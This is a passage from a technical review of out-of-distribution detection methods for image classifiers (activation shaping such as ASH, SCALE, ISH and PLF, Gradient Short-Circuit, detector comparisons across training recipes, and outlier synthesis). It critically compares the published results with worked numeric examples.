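This variant is called ASH-S. It needs the exponential because multiplying the surviving activations by $r$ alone would bring their sum back to $Q$, the original total, for every input.

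ASH worked well in practice, but its inventors couldn't explain why and asked other researchers to find an explanation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, tested its two steps, deletion and scaling, separately on ImageNet. As they raised the percentile to 85, detection got steadily worse with deletion alone and steadily better with scaling alone, while ASH's results fell between the two.

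Deletion alone can sometimes help. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the variant of ASH that only deletes activations raised AUROC on a ResNet-50 from 81.0% to 83.0%. The rescaling variant reached 90.3%, so most of the benefit came from scaling there too.

### SCALE keeps every activation

SCALE, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, uses the same ratio $r$ but deletes nothing:

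$$h_i^{\text{SCALE}} = e^{r} h_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

For example, an ID input might have activations (3, 2.5, 2.3, 2.2) and an OOD input (6, 3, 0.5, 0.5), both summing to 10. With the percentile set at the median, $Q_p$ is the sum of the two largest activations, which is 5.5 for the ID input and 9 for the OOD input. The ratios of the total to $Q_p$ are $10/5.5 = 1.82$ and $10/9 = 1.11$, so the scaling factors are $e^{1.82} = 6.16$ and $e^{1.11} = 3.04$. The input with evenly spread activations is scaled by about twice as much as the one with peaked activations.

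If a class has a weight of 1 on every feature and no bias, its logit is the sum of the activations. The next table compares the methods on the two inputs.

| Method | Logit, ID input | Logit, OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 |
| ReAct with a cap of 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Deleting the lower half | 5.5 | 9 |
| ASH | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| SCALE | 61.6 | 30.4 |

The inputs have the same original logits, but SCALE separates them by the shape of their feature vectors, which the output layer discards. Deleting small activations removes more from the ID input because they make up a larger share of its total activation.

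A common factor hardly affects which class wins, because it multiplies every class's weighted sum equally. Xu and colleagues claim that the order of the logits stays exactly the same, but their formula leaves the biases unscaled:

$$W^\top h^{\text{SCALE}} + b = e^{r}\left(W^\top h + e^{-r} b\right)$$

SCALE therefore ranks the classes as if their biases had shrunk. Suppose two classes have weighted sums of 5.1 and 5.0 and biases of 0 and 0.2. The second class scores higher, 5.2 to 5.1, but if SCALE multiplies the weighted sums by 6.16, the first scores higher, 31.4 to 31.0. The order can change only when the scores are close and the class with the smaller weighted sum has the larger bias. Accuracy on ImageNet was 76.18% both with and without SCALE.

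The factor must also differ between inputs, since dividing all logits by one constant (temperature scaling) would leave the ranking by maximum logit unchanged.

The table gives AUROC for the older torchvision ResNet-50 weights.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 76.18% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 75.58% |
| ASH | 79.6% | 96.5% | 75.51% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 76.18% |

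SCALE matches ASH on far-OOD inputs and beats it by almost 2 points on near-OOD inputs. On a DenseNet-101, SCALE lowered average FPR95 from the energy score's 26.6% to 12.6% for CIFAR-10, and from 68.5% to 39.0% for CIFAR-100.

Xu and colleagues selected the 85th percentile on a validation set that included OOD images. At the 70th percentile, AUROC was about 1.5 points lower on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, so a poor choice would lose only part of the gain. SCALE applies the same percentile to every input, while *AdaSCALE* (2025) adapts the scaling to each one.

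### What SCALE assumes about activations

SCALE works if ID inputs spread their activation more evenly over the features than OOD inputs do. Xu and colleagues derive this by modeling activations as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with negative values set to zero. If $\mu/\sigma$ is higher for ID inputs, their largest activations make up a smaller share of the total, so their $r$ is higher.

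For example, suppose $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.5 for ID inputs and 0 for OOD inputs. The top 15% of activations then make up about 44% of the total for ID inputs and 58% for OOD inputs, which gives factors of 9.6 and 5.5, respectively.

The evidence for the normal distribution is weak. Xu and colleagues applied a chi-square test to the activations of each image and took average p-values above 0.05 as support. The averages ranged from 0.08 for iNaturalist to 0.30 for ImageNet, but they would be about 0.5 if the model were exactly right. Still, SCALE only needs a difference in evenness, and the measured ratios for ImageNet and iNaturalist images separate clearly.

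The assumption can hold less well for near-OOD inputs. For example, a pickup truck may activate the usual truck features as evenly as a CIFAR-10 truck does, and so receive a similar factor.

### ISH gives typical training images more weight

Xu and colleagues use the same ratio to guide training. Their method, intermediate tensor shaping (ISH), fine-tunes a trained classifier on its own ID data and treats images with a high $r$ as the most typical.

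The forward pass stays the same. During the backward pass, ISH multiplies each image's activations by its factor when it computes the update to the output weights:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \sum_i e^{r_i}\, h(x_i)\,(p_i - y_i)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $y_i$ is the label vector. If the two inputs in the earlier example were training images, the evenly spread one would count about twice as much as the peaked one. ISH reduces the influence of peaked images without removing them, while Unleashing Mask makes the network forget some of what it learned.

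Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 for 10 epochs, about a ninth of its original training and a third of the extra epochs they gave several competing methods. AugMix, one of the alternatives, trains on blends of differently distorted copies of the same image. Every row of the table shows AUROC with SCALE as the detector.

| Training | Total epochs | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
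| Original weights | 90 | 81.4% | 96.5% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100 | 82.7% | 96.2% | 76.8% |
| ISH | 100 | 84.0% | 96.8% | 76.7% |
| RegMixup | 120 | 80.9% | 95.9% | 76.9% |
| AugMix | 180 | 83.6% | 96.0% | 77.6% |

The second row is the fairest comparison for ISH. Near-OOD AUROC rose by 2.7 points with ISH, but ordinary training for the same number of epochs accounted for about half of that. The weighting added 1.3 points on near-OOD inputs and 0.6 on far-OOD ones. Compared with ordinary further training, the weighting also lowered FPR95 from 59.3% to 55.7% on near-OOD inputs and from 18.5% to 15.6% on far-OOD ones.

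Even this gain could come partly from larger updates. Since $r$ is at least 1 when activations cannot be negative, ISH multiplies every image's contribution to the output layer's updates by at least $e \approx 2.7$. A better control would multiply every contribution by the average factor. Xu and colleagues also found that a very small weight decay, 0.000005, helped detection, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weighting only if both runs used that value.

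ISH's emphasis on typical images may also be weaker than it appears. As in Unleashing Mask, images that the network already classifies with near certainty contribute very little to the gradient, and doubling their factor hardly changes this. ISH may therefore mostly redistribute weight among images that the network does not yet classify confidently. Connecting ISH with Zhu and colleagues' account of atypical samples would require checking whether images with peaked activations are also the ones the network fits late.

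### An information-theoretic derivation

ReAct applies the same function to every activation, leaving values below the cap unchanged and lowering values above it to the cap. Mondal and colleagues ask which function is best for given distributions of ID and OOD activations. Their paper extends a 2025 conference version.

Let $Z$ be an original activation, $\tilde Z$ its reshaped version, and $Y$ a label that is 0 for ID and 1 for OOD. They allow $\tilde Z$ to include random noise, and choose its distribution to minimise

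$$L = -\big[D(p_1 \Vert p_0) + D(p_0 \Vert p_1)\big] + \alpha\big[I(Z;\tilde Z) - \beta I(\tilde Z;Y)\big]$$

The distributions of $\tilde Z$ for ID and OOD inputs are $p_0$ and $p_1$. The first term rewards a larger difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$. The second term, called the information bottleneck, uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. It penalises information that $\tilde Z$ keeps about $Z$, but rewards information about whether the input is OOD. A larger $\alpha$ forces more compression.

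They treat the activations as independent and model each $\tilde Z$ as normally distributed around a mean $\mu(Z)$. This mean is the shaping function, which they optimise numerically. With normally distributed ID activations, the best function depends on the assumed OOD distribution:

- If OOD activations are also normal, the function rises and then flattens under strong compression, as in ReAct. Under weak compression, it falls at high values.
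- If OOD activations follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, the function also sets small activations to zero, as ASH does.
- A variant of the inverse Gaussian distribution, which puts OOD activations mostly where ID ones are rare, gives a similar result.

They also added noise to ImageNet photographs and used the noisy versions as OOD inputs. The best functions for noisier images compressed more, which supports the idea that capping protects against noisy activations.

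This derivation shows which assumptions would make a shaping rule sensible, but not whether those assumptions will hold for future inputs. It also covers only functions that treat each activation separately, so it cannot explain SCALE, whose scaling factor depends on all of an input's activations.

Mondal and colleagues use their result to build a practical detector called PLF. It uses a function made of three straight segments, with seven settings and breakpoints at percentiles of the ID activations. They tune the settings by trying 100 combinations on ID and OOD validation images. For ImageNet, they used 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies far-OOD test images.

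On the ImageNet ResNet-50, PLF had an average AUROC of 89.0%, compared with 88.7% for ASH, 87.2% for ReAct and 84.0% for energy. The comparison did not include SCALE. Xu and colleagues tested SCALE on the same network, and its AUROCs average 90.5% over the same five OOD datasets, so PLF does not appear to improve on SCALE for this network.

A separate experiment tuned PLF for ImageNet with Gaussian noise instead of OOD photographs, so it is more relevant to a user who has only ID data. On a ResNet-50, PLF reduced FPR95 from 61.0% with energy to 35.8%, compared with 42.3% for ReAct. On a ViT-B/16, PLF reduced it from 74.0% to 67.7%. The corresponding CIFAR results are less informative because the tuning used the CIFAR test images and part of iSUN, one of the OOD test sets.

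### Gradient Short-Circuit removes selected features

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, also assume that an OOD input owes its high confidence to a few features, while an ID input draws on many. Their method, GSC, looks for those few by measuring how strongly each feature affects the predicted class:

1. Run the network and find the predicted class $c$.
2. Compute the gradient $g = \partial f_c / \partial h$.
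3. Set the 5% of features with the largest $|g_i|$ to zero.
4. Estimate the new logits from the old ones and their gradients, and compute the energy score.

The estimate in the last step is a first-order approximation:

$$f(h') \approx f(h) + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right)(h' - h)$$

GSC avoids a second pass through the layers that follow $h$, but it still took 1.98 times as long as computing the maximum softmax probability, compared with 1.07 times for ReAct.

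Gu and colleagues apply GSC at the last hidden layer by default. The output layer is linear, so $g$ equals the class weights $w_c$, and every input assigned to a class should lose the same features, those with the largest absolute weights for that class. The approximation would then be exact and would need no gradient computation. Yet they report that the approximate and exact energy scores differ by 0.06 on average for ID inputs and 0.10 for OOD inputs. Their code may therefore change the features before a nonlinear step, in which case it implements a different method from the one just described.

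The theoretical argument for choosing these features is also incomplete. Gu and colleagues state that GSC, which deletes a few features, is optimal among changes of limited size, but the best change in their proof adjusts every feature in proportion to its gradient.

The reported FPR95 on a DenseNet-101 was 7.9% for CIFAR-10 and 23.2% for CIFAR-100, compared with 15.1% and 41.4% for ASH. With CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 was still 82.4%, compared with 88.2% for energy. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by half a percentage point.

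Several inconsistencies make these results hard to rely on:

- The CIFAR-100 result for the same 5% setting is 23.2% in the main comparison but 25.8% in the ablations.
- Removing a random 5% of features gave an FPR95 of 45.3%, far below the 68.5% for energy on the intact network. The paper's explanation does not predict so large a gain from random removal.
- Five baseline rows in the ResNet-50 comparison are identical to the MobileNet rows in the ReAct paper. Compared with that paper's ResNet-50 averages, these rows make the maximum softmax probability, energy and ReAct look worse, and ODIN and Mahalanobis look better.

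The last problem changes the conclusion for some datasets. GSC's FPR95 on the ResNet-50 was 33.3% for SUN and 43.7% for Places, while the ReAct paper reports 24.2% and 33.9% for ReAct on a ResNet-50. But GSC does better on iNaturalist and textures, and its average of 24.9% is below ReAct's 31.4%.

Gu and colleagues compared different shares of features to remove on the same six OOD datasets as in their main CIFAR results. In this ablation, removing 5% of features gave an FPR95 of 25.8%. Removing 10% lowered it only to 24.1%, but removing 2% raised it to 34.9%. A user with only ID data would not know how many features to remove.

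### Why a shaping rule can fail on another network

ReAct, ASH and SCALE mostly build on patterns observed in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Architecture, training data and training recipe can all change these patterns. The table gives average AUROCs from Mondal and colleagues. The ViT-B/16 row uses a different set of OOD datasets and PLF tuned on noise, so its scores are comparable only with each other.

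| Network and ID data | Energy | ReAct | ASH | PLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.0% | 87.2% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 88.1% | 88.8% | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 77.4% | 91.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 67.7% | 76.9% | 18.5% | 81.1% |

ASH improved out-of-distribution detection on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-200 but lowered AUROC by almost 13 points when the same architecture was trained on CIFAR-10. ASH also improved detection on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 alone does not explain the drop.

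The rule behind SCALE would fail in the same way if the activation shapes were reversed. Suppose another network gives ID inputs the peaked activations (6, 3, 0.5, 0.5) and OOD inputs the even ones (3, 2.5, 2.3, 2.2). The formula then doubles the OOD score relative to the ID score. This could happen if the network learned to recognise each class by a few specialised features, and an unfamiliar image weakly activated many of them.

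Transformer features can be negative, so the ratio $r$ no longer measures evenness. An ID input with features (4, 1, −2, −3) has a total of zero, so its ratio is 0 and its factor is 1. An OOD input with features (2, 1, 0.5, −0.5) has a ratio of 1 and a factor of 2.7, although its features are weaker. This may help explain why ASH ranks inputs almost backwards on the ViT-B/16.

A different training recipe can make a rule fail even when the architecture and training images stay the same, as ASH's collapse on the newer torchvision ResNet-50 weights showed. Implementation also matters. For ReAct on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 26.5%, and Mondal and colleagues report 82.0%. Their OOD datasets differ slightly, but the FPR95 of the energy score was 26.6% and 31.7%, respectively, so the datasets alone can hardly explain the gap.

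PLF avoids the worst failures partly because one of its possible settings is a straight line that leaves activations nearly unchanged. This setting can be selected during tuning if capping or deleting activations makes detection worse on the validation data. This protection depends on having OOD images, or noise that affects the features in a similar enough way. ID data can show how evenly a network spreads its activation on familiar inputs, but not whether unfamiliar inputs will make it more peaked or more even.

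## Comparison with standard detectors

Many researchers expect more accurate classifiers to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Vaze and colleagues reported in *Open-Set Recognition* (2022) that networks with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at detecting images from new classes. If this were always true, improving a classifier's accuracy would also improve its detection, and developers would have little need for repairs such as Unleashing Mask or AugDelete.

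Krumpl and colleagues doubted this because earlier studies had compared networks of different architectures and sizes, often with only a few detectors. Architecture can affect both accuracy and detection, so a correlation across architectures does not show how a better training recipe affects detection in the same network.

### 56 networks with one architecture

The comparison covered 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in how they were trained. One used the original recipe, 15 came from experiments with adversarial training (training on images altered to mislead the network), 22 used different kinds of image augmentation, seven were pretrained with contrastive or self-supervised methods, and ten used modern recipes designed for high accuracy. The last network kept its spatial filters at random values.

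The comparison tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight OOD datasets. Two were near-OOD, three were far-OOD, and the other three were one each of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and synthetic images.

Among networks with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.19%, AUROC rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was −0.082, a very weak decline. Across all the networks it was 0.04, which on its own would suggest no relationship.

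The rise comes mostly from adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and compresses the differences between logits. The rise therefore shows that this kind of damage hurts both tasks, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary improvements in accuracy.

How a recipe achieves its accuracy matters, and the decline does not show that accuracy itself harms out-of-distribution detection. The network trained with AugMix had the highest average AUROC of all 56 networks (89.7%), and its accuracy of 77.6% was above the baseline. A network trained with mixup had almost the same accuracy but an average AUROC of 84.1%. The newer torchvision recipe, v2, produced the most accurate network (80.9%), which had the second-lowest average AUROC (74.3%).

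Only 26 of the networks are more accurate than the baseline, and several of those use mixup or a variant of it. A different selection of modern recipes could easily make the decline steeper or remove it.

### Which detectors depend on the recipe

SCALE and ReAct declined the most as accuracy rose above the baseline. The entropy-based score GEN declined very little, as did GRAM, which compares activation statistics from many layers with those of the training images. KL matching, which compares an input's predicted probabilities with the typical prediction for each class, did not decline.

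The table shows how two detectors deteriorate as the recipe changes. FPR95 is for iNaturalist images.

| Recipe | Accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| Torchvision v2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct is the better detector for the first three networks but the worse one for the fourth. ReAct relies on ID images having even average activations, and Krumpl and colleagues found that this pattern gradually changed from one recipe to the next. In the v2 network, the share of activations close to zero was more than 100 times as high as in the original.

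Despite its steep decline, SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks (5.2 out of 21) because it performs so well on networks that suit it. GRAM came second with 6.5 and was more consistent, losing only 1.7 AUROC points on average relative to the original network. SCALE is a good choice for a network known to have had standard training, while GRAM is safer if the training recipe is unknown or heavily regularised.

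The ranking also depends on how the detectors were tuned. Krumpl and colleagues chose new settings for every network, using held-out ID and OOD images. They tried seven percentiles for SCALE and six for ReAct, so keeping an old cap on a new network does not fully explain ReAct's decline. But SCALE's lead depends partly on tuning with OOD images, which a user with only ID data would not have. GRAM was one of 13 detectors with no settings to search, so its result should apply more directly to such a user.

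AUROC depended partly on which detector was paired with which network. This pairing explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. The type of OOD data explained another 34%.

### Why accuracy helps some scores more than others

Some detectors treat ID images that the network misclassifies as unfamiliar. Krumpl and colleagues therefore computed AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. The averages over all networks were:

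| Detector | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect predictions. If accuracy rises from 56% to 76% and nothing else changes, 20% of the ID images move from the second column to the first. This raises the AUROC by 4.6 points for the maximum softmax probability, by one point for the nearest-neighbour score, and not at all for GRAM. This fits the steep rise that Krumpl and colleagues found for the maximum softmax probability and the modest one for nearest neighbours.

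Changes in the number of correct predictions cannot explain the whole pattern, because AUROC also rose and then fell within each of the two groups of ID images. The recipes must also change how the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images compare.

### Comparing networks and comparing stages

Zhu and colleagues saw detection decline late in the training of single networks, which is compatible with better detection in more accurate networks once training is finished. Suppose network A reaches an FPR95 of 40% midway through training and ends at 50%, with an accuracy of 90%. Network B reaches 30% midway and ends at 42%, with an accuracy of 94%. At the end of training, B is more accurate and detects better than A, though both networks detected better midway.

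The 56-network study used finished networks, so it cannot show whether any of them had peaked earlier. The closest evidence comes from its 90-epoch and 180-epoch versions of PixMix, an augmentation that blends training images with fractals and similar pictures. The longer run was more accurate (78.2% against 77.4%) but had a slightly lower average AUROC (87.3% against 88.1%). These are separate runs, and a difference of less than a point could be due to chance.

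The remedy depends on why detection is poor. An earlier checkpoint may help if detection declined during training, but might not if mixup weakened the logits from the start. Accuracy on ID data does not indicate which problem a network has.

### Choosing a detector from the geometry of the features

If the best detector depends on the network, identifying it without OOD images would help. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to do this by measuring the network's features.

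The comparison covered 22 detectors and two architectures: VGG-13, a plain convolutional network trained from scratch, and a pretrained ViT that was then fine-tuned. Each training method was run with five random seeds. The in-distribution (ID) datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. For each setting, the comparison identified the detectors whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

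They also divided the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by measuring their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The detectors that most often reached the top group were:

| Network | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| ViT | No consistent winner | Kernel PCA reconstruction | pNML, residual, ViM |

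CTM measures the angle between an input's features and the class means, and fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. Kernel PCA reconstruction measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features account for the input's features. pNML estimates how easily the output layer could be refitted to give the input any label.

This pattern is related to neural collapse, in which the output weights align with the class means. One measure of misalignment between them ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViTs, so collapse was weaker in the ViTs. Detectors based on class means and boundaries did well when collapse was strong, while those based on reconstruction did better when it was weak. Networks with similar collapse measurements also had similar detector rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70.

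Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple model to predict good detectors from eight such measurements, all made on ID training data. They fitted it to the VGG-13 results and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, selecting about eight of the 22 detectors for each. They measured each shortlist's regret, or how much worse its best detector performed than the best of all 22. Regret was 55% to 80% lower than when always using CTM, the strongest single detector.

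That comparison favours the shortlist, since eight detectors have more chances to include a good one, and a user without OOD data could not tell which of the eight is best. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer baseline:

| OOD group | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

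The measurements help here, reducing regret by 36% to 65% relative to random choice. For ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones. The method also has to learn from other networks' OOD results, though it needs none from the network in question. For now, it can narrow the choice only between closely related convolutional networks.

Their tuning is closer to the ID-only restriction than that of Krumpl and colleagues. They chose the detector settings that best separated correct predictions from mistakes on a validation set of ID images. This requires no outliers, but the best settings for finding mistakes may not be the best for finding new classes.

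### What each method requires

The table compares the main recovery methods with standard scores and outlier exposure. The "None" entries under accuracy apply when the original network or output layer still assigns the labels.

| Method | Data needed | Changes to weights | OOD data used for tuning | Loss of accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy | None | None | None | None | Negligible |
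| Mahalanobis (last layer) | Training features and labels | None | None | None | One pass over the training set |
| Nearest neighbour | Stored training features | None | Sometimes, to choose $k$ | None | A search for every input |
| ViM | Training features | None | None | None | One pass over the training set |
| Unleashing Mask | Training images | All weights fine-tuned | House numbers | 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 10.3 on CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning |
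| UMAP | Training images | Learned mask | House numbers | None | Learning the mask, then two networks per input |
| AugDelete | 20–30% of training images | Output layer refitted | None needed | 0.6 points on ResNet-50 | 15 epochs on stored features |
| DICE | Average training features | Mask on output layer | Gaussian noise | None | Negligible |
| OPNP | Training images, 1% can be enough | Mask on output layer | 50,000 OOD images | None | One pass over the images used |
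| ReAct | ID activations | None | Gaussian noise | None | Negligible |
| SCALE | None | None | OOD validation images | None | Negligible |
| Outlier exposure | Training images and separate outliers | Network trained on both | Outliers enter training itself | Depends on the training setup | Training on a second set of images |

A user who has only in-distribution data can apply AugDelete, ViM and the basic scores as published, and could also tune DICE and ReAct on noise.

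Ye and colleagues ran several of the detectors on the same networks. Each figure in the table below is an FPR95, averaged over six OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet-100. The methods' published error rates come from different networks and OOD datasets, so adding them to the table would not give a valid ranking.

| Network and ID data | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | ReAct |
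|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 26.7% | 55.7% | 38.4% | 27.8% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 36.7% | 31.0% | 71.2% | 20.9% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 69.4% | 93.9% | 61.6% | 50.6% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 69.0% | 58.5% | 50.8% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 68.3% | 59.9% | 82.7% | 67.4% | 44.1% |

Energy, ViM and ReAct each come first in at least one row. Mahalanobis is the worst of the five detectors in four rows and second best in the other. Replacing the maximum softmax probability with energy improves detection in every row and adds no overhead, so energy is a reasonable baseline for more complicated repairs to beat.

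### Making outliers from training images

Another way to use ID data is to turn parts of it into artificial outliers and train the network on those. This method resembles outlier exposure but needs no separate collection of images.

Ye and colleagues take their outliers from the backgrounds of training images. A photograph of a bird may contain branches and sky, which also appear in photographs of unfamiliar things. If the background strongly activates the features, an unfamiliar image with a similar background can receive a high score.

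Their method fine-tunes a finished classifier. Before the last pooling step, a convolutional network has a separate feature vector $z_j$ for each location in the image. The method applies the output layer to each of these vectors and treats a location as background if the probability of the image's correct class is below a threshold $\delta$. It then penalises background vectors that are longer than a margin $\mu$:

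$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z \in B}\max(\lVert z\rVert - \mu,\, 0)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $B$ is the set of background vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a margin of 2, a vector of length 5 adds 3 to the sum, and one of length 1.5 adds nothing.

The next table gives FPR95 and AUROC. VOS and NPOS also train on artificial outliers, which they create in feature space from ID features near the edges of the classes.

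| Network and ID data | Energy, original network | VOS | NPOS | Energy after background training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 26.7% / 93.2% | 27.0% / 94.0% | 18.7% / 96.3% | 15.8% / 97.3% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 69.4% / 83.6% | 80.5% / 79.0% | 45.8% / 88.3% | 35.2% / 92.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 59.9% / 88.2% | 57.9% / 88.1% | 36.1% / 92.2% | 33.4% / 93.7% |

The improvements are large, but artificial outliers do not always help, as with VOS on CIFAR-100. The benefit of background training also depends on what the OOD images look like. With ReAct as the detector on ImageNet-100, background training lowered FPR95 from 47.6% to 25.9% on SUN, whose scene photographs share many backgrounds with the training images, but raised it from 30.6% to 34.6% on iNaturalist.

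The selection rule does not fully match the explanation. If the network has learned to associate branches with birds, it may give a patch of branches a 40% probability of being a bird. This is well above the threshold of 0.1 or 0.01, so the method does not treat the patch as background. The penalty therefore misses the most misleading backgrounds and acts on those that do not resemble the correct class.

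Ye and colleagues also do not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning. The CIFAR networks trained for another 30 epochs, starting from a high learning rate and without one of the original augmentations. As with ISH, some of the improvement could come from the further training itself. Accuracy on ID images is not reported, so it is unclear whether the method reduces it. Ye and colleagues chose different values of $\delta$ and $\mu$ for different datasets without explaining how, so it is also unclear whether someone without OOD images could tune the method.

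Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 conference, alters the object and keeps the background. The method, ASCOOD, computes how each pixel affects the logit $f_y$ of the correct class and adds a multiple of this gradient to the image:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient is usually largest on the object, so adding it with a large enough $\alpha$ destroys the object and leaves most of the background intact. It also tends to raise the logit of the correct class. For a photo of a bird, the resulting image has no recognisable bird, but the network still classifies it as one, which makes it a hard outlier. Subtracting the gradient did not produce useful outliers.

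The network then learns to classify the original images and to predict equal probabilities for all classes on the altered ones. ASCOOD also rescales each feature vector to mean zero and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. With $m$ features, every vector then has length $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$, so the network cannot become more confident just by lengthening them. Background training, by contrast, relies on unfamiliar images having shorter feature vectors than familiar ones.

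Regmi argues that the loss on outliers must not overpower the classification loss, and gives its derivative with respect to logit $k$ as $p'_k - 1/C$, where $p'_k$ is the predicted probability for the altered image and $C$ is the number of classes. But the paper defines the outlier loss as the divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution, whose derivative is

$$p'_k\Big(\log p'_k - \sum_j p'_j \log p'_j\Big)$$

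The simpler formula is for the divergence in the other direction. With two classes and a prediction of 99%, it gives 0.49, while the loss as defined gives about 0.05. The outlier loss is therefore much weaker on confident mistakes than the argument assumes. This affects the explanation but not the measured results.

ASCOOD helps most on OOD images that share a background with the training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a network can learn to classify the background. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 77.2% when the OOD inputs were water and land scenes. Regmi reports that ASCOOD improved FPR95 by about 59% over the next best of more than 30 methods, and by about 15% on CelebA, a dataset of faces.

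The gains were smaller for closely related classes. On unfamiliar types of aircraft, ASCOOD's AUROC was about 3 points higher than the 86.8% achieved by a Mahalanobis variant. On unfamiliar cars, ASCOOD improved on ReAct by about 5 points in FPR95 and 3 in AUROC.

Real outliers are not always better than artificial ones. On Waterbirds, outlier exposure with photographs of cars did worse than ASCOOD, which makes its outliers from the training images. ASCOOD's outliers keep the water and land backgrounds that mislead the classifier, and the car photographs lack them.

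ASCOOD needs no external outliers, but the networks in the bird, face, aircraft and car experiments started from ImageNet weights, so they had already been trained on many images outside the ID data. These results therefore do not show how well ASCOOD works for a network trained only on the ID dataset. The CIFAR networks, however, were trained from scratch.

### How the benchmark changes the ranking

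How detectors rank depends on which OOD datasets a benchmark includes. In the ImageNet-100 results of Ye and colleagues, ViM did better than energy on textures, with an FPR95 of 20.1% compared with 51.4%, but worse on iNaturalist images, with 84.9% compared with 64.6%. Energy does better on average because three of the four OOD datasets contain natural scenes or wildlife. A benchmark with more textures would favour ViM.

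Even image preparation can reverse a result. LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize contain cropped and shrunken photographs, respectively, from the same collection of scenes. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, DICE lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 61.1% to 32.3% on the cropped images but raised it from 58.0% to 85.8% on the resized ones.

OpenOOD v1.5 reduces some of this variation by giving researchers shared datasets, code and tuning rules. It also reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, so that good results on easy images don't obscure poor results on hard ones. But two groups may be too few. For a ViT trained on CIFAR-100, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found eight statistically tied detectors in a single far group. When they split off a middle group, kernel PCA reconstruction performed best in that group, while the residual and ViM performed best in the remaining far group.

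The results also depend on which ID images are used. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use only those that the network classifies correctly, while OpenOOD v1.5 includes the misclassified ones. In the averages from Krumpl and colleagues, the maximum softmax probability beats the nearest-neighbour score by 1.6 points when only correctly classified images are included. When all ID images are included, its AUROC falls to about 85%, below the nearest-neighbour score's 87.9%. A detector that flags misclassified ID images may be useful in practice, but it does not recognise new classes by doing so.

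Some OOD test sets for ImageNet contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. A scene photograph labelled "OOD" might show a park bench, which is an ImageNet class, and a good detector that accepts it as familiar then counts as wrong. Suppose a fifth of an OOD set consists of such images and the detector accepts 95% of them. If its true FPR95 is 20%, the measured value is

$$0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 35\%$$

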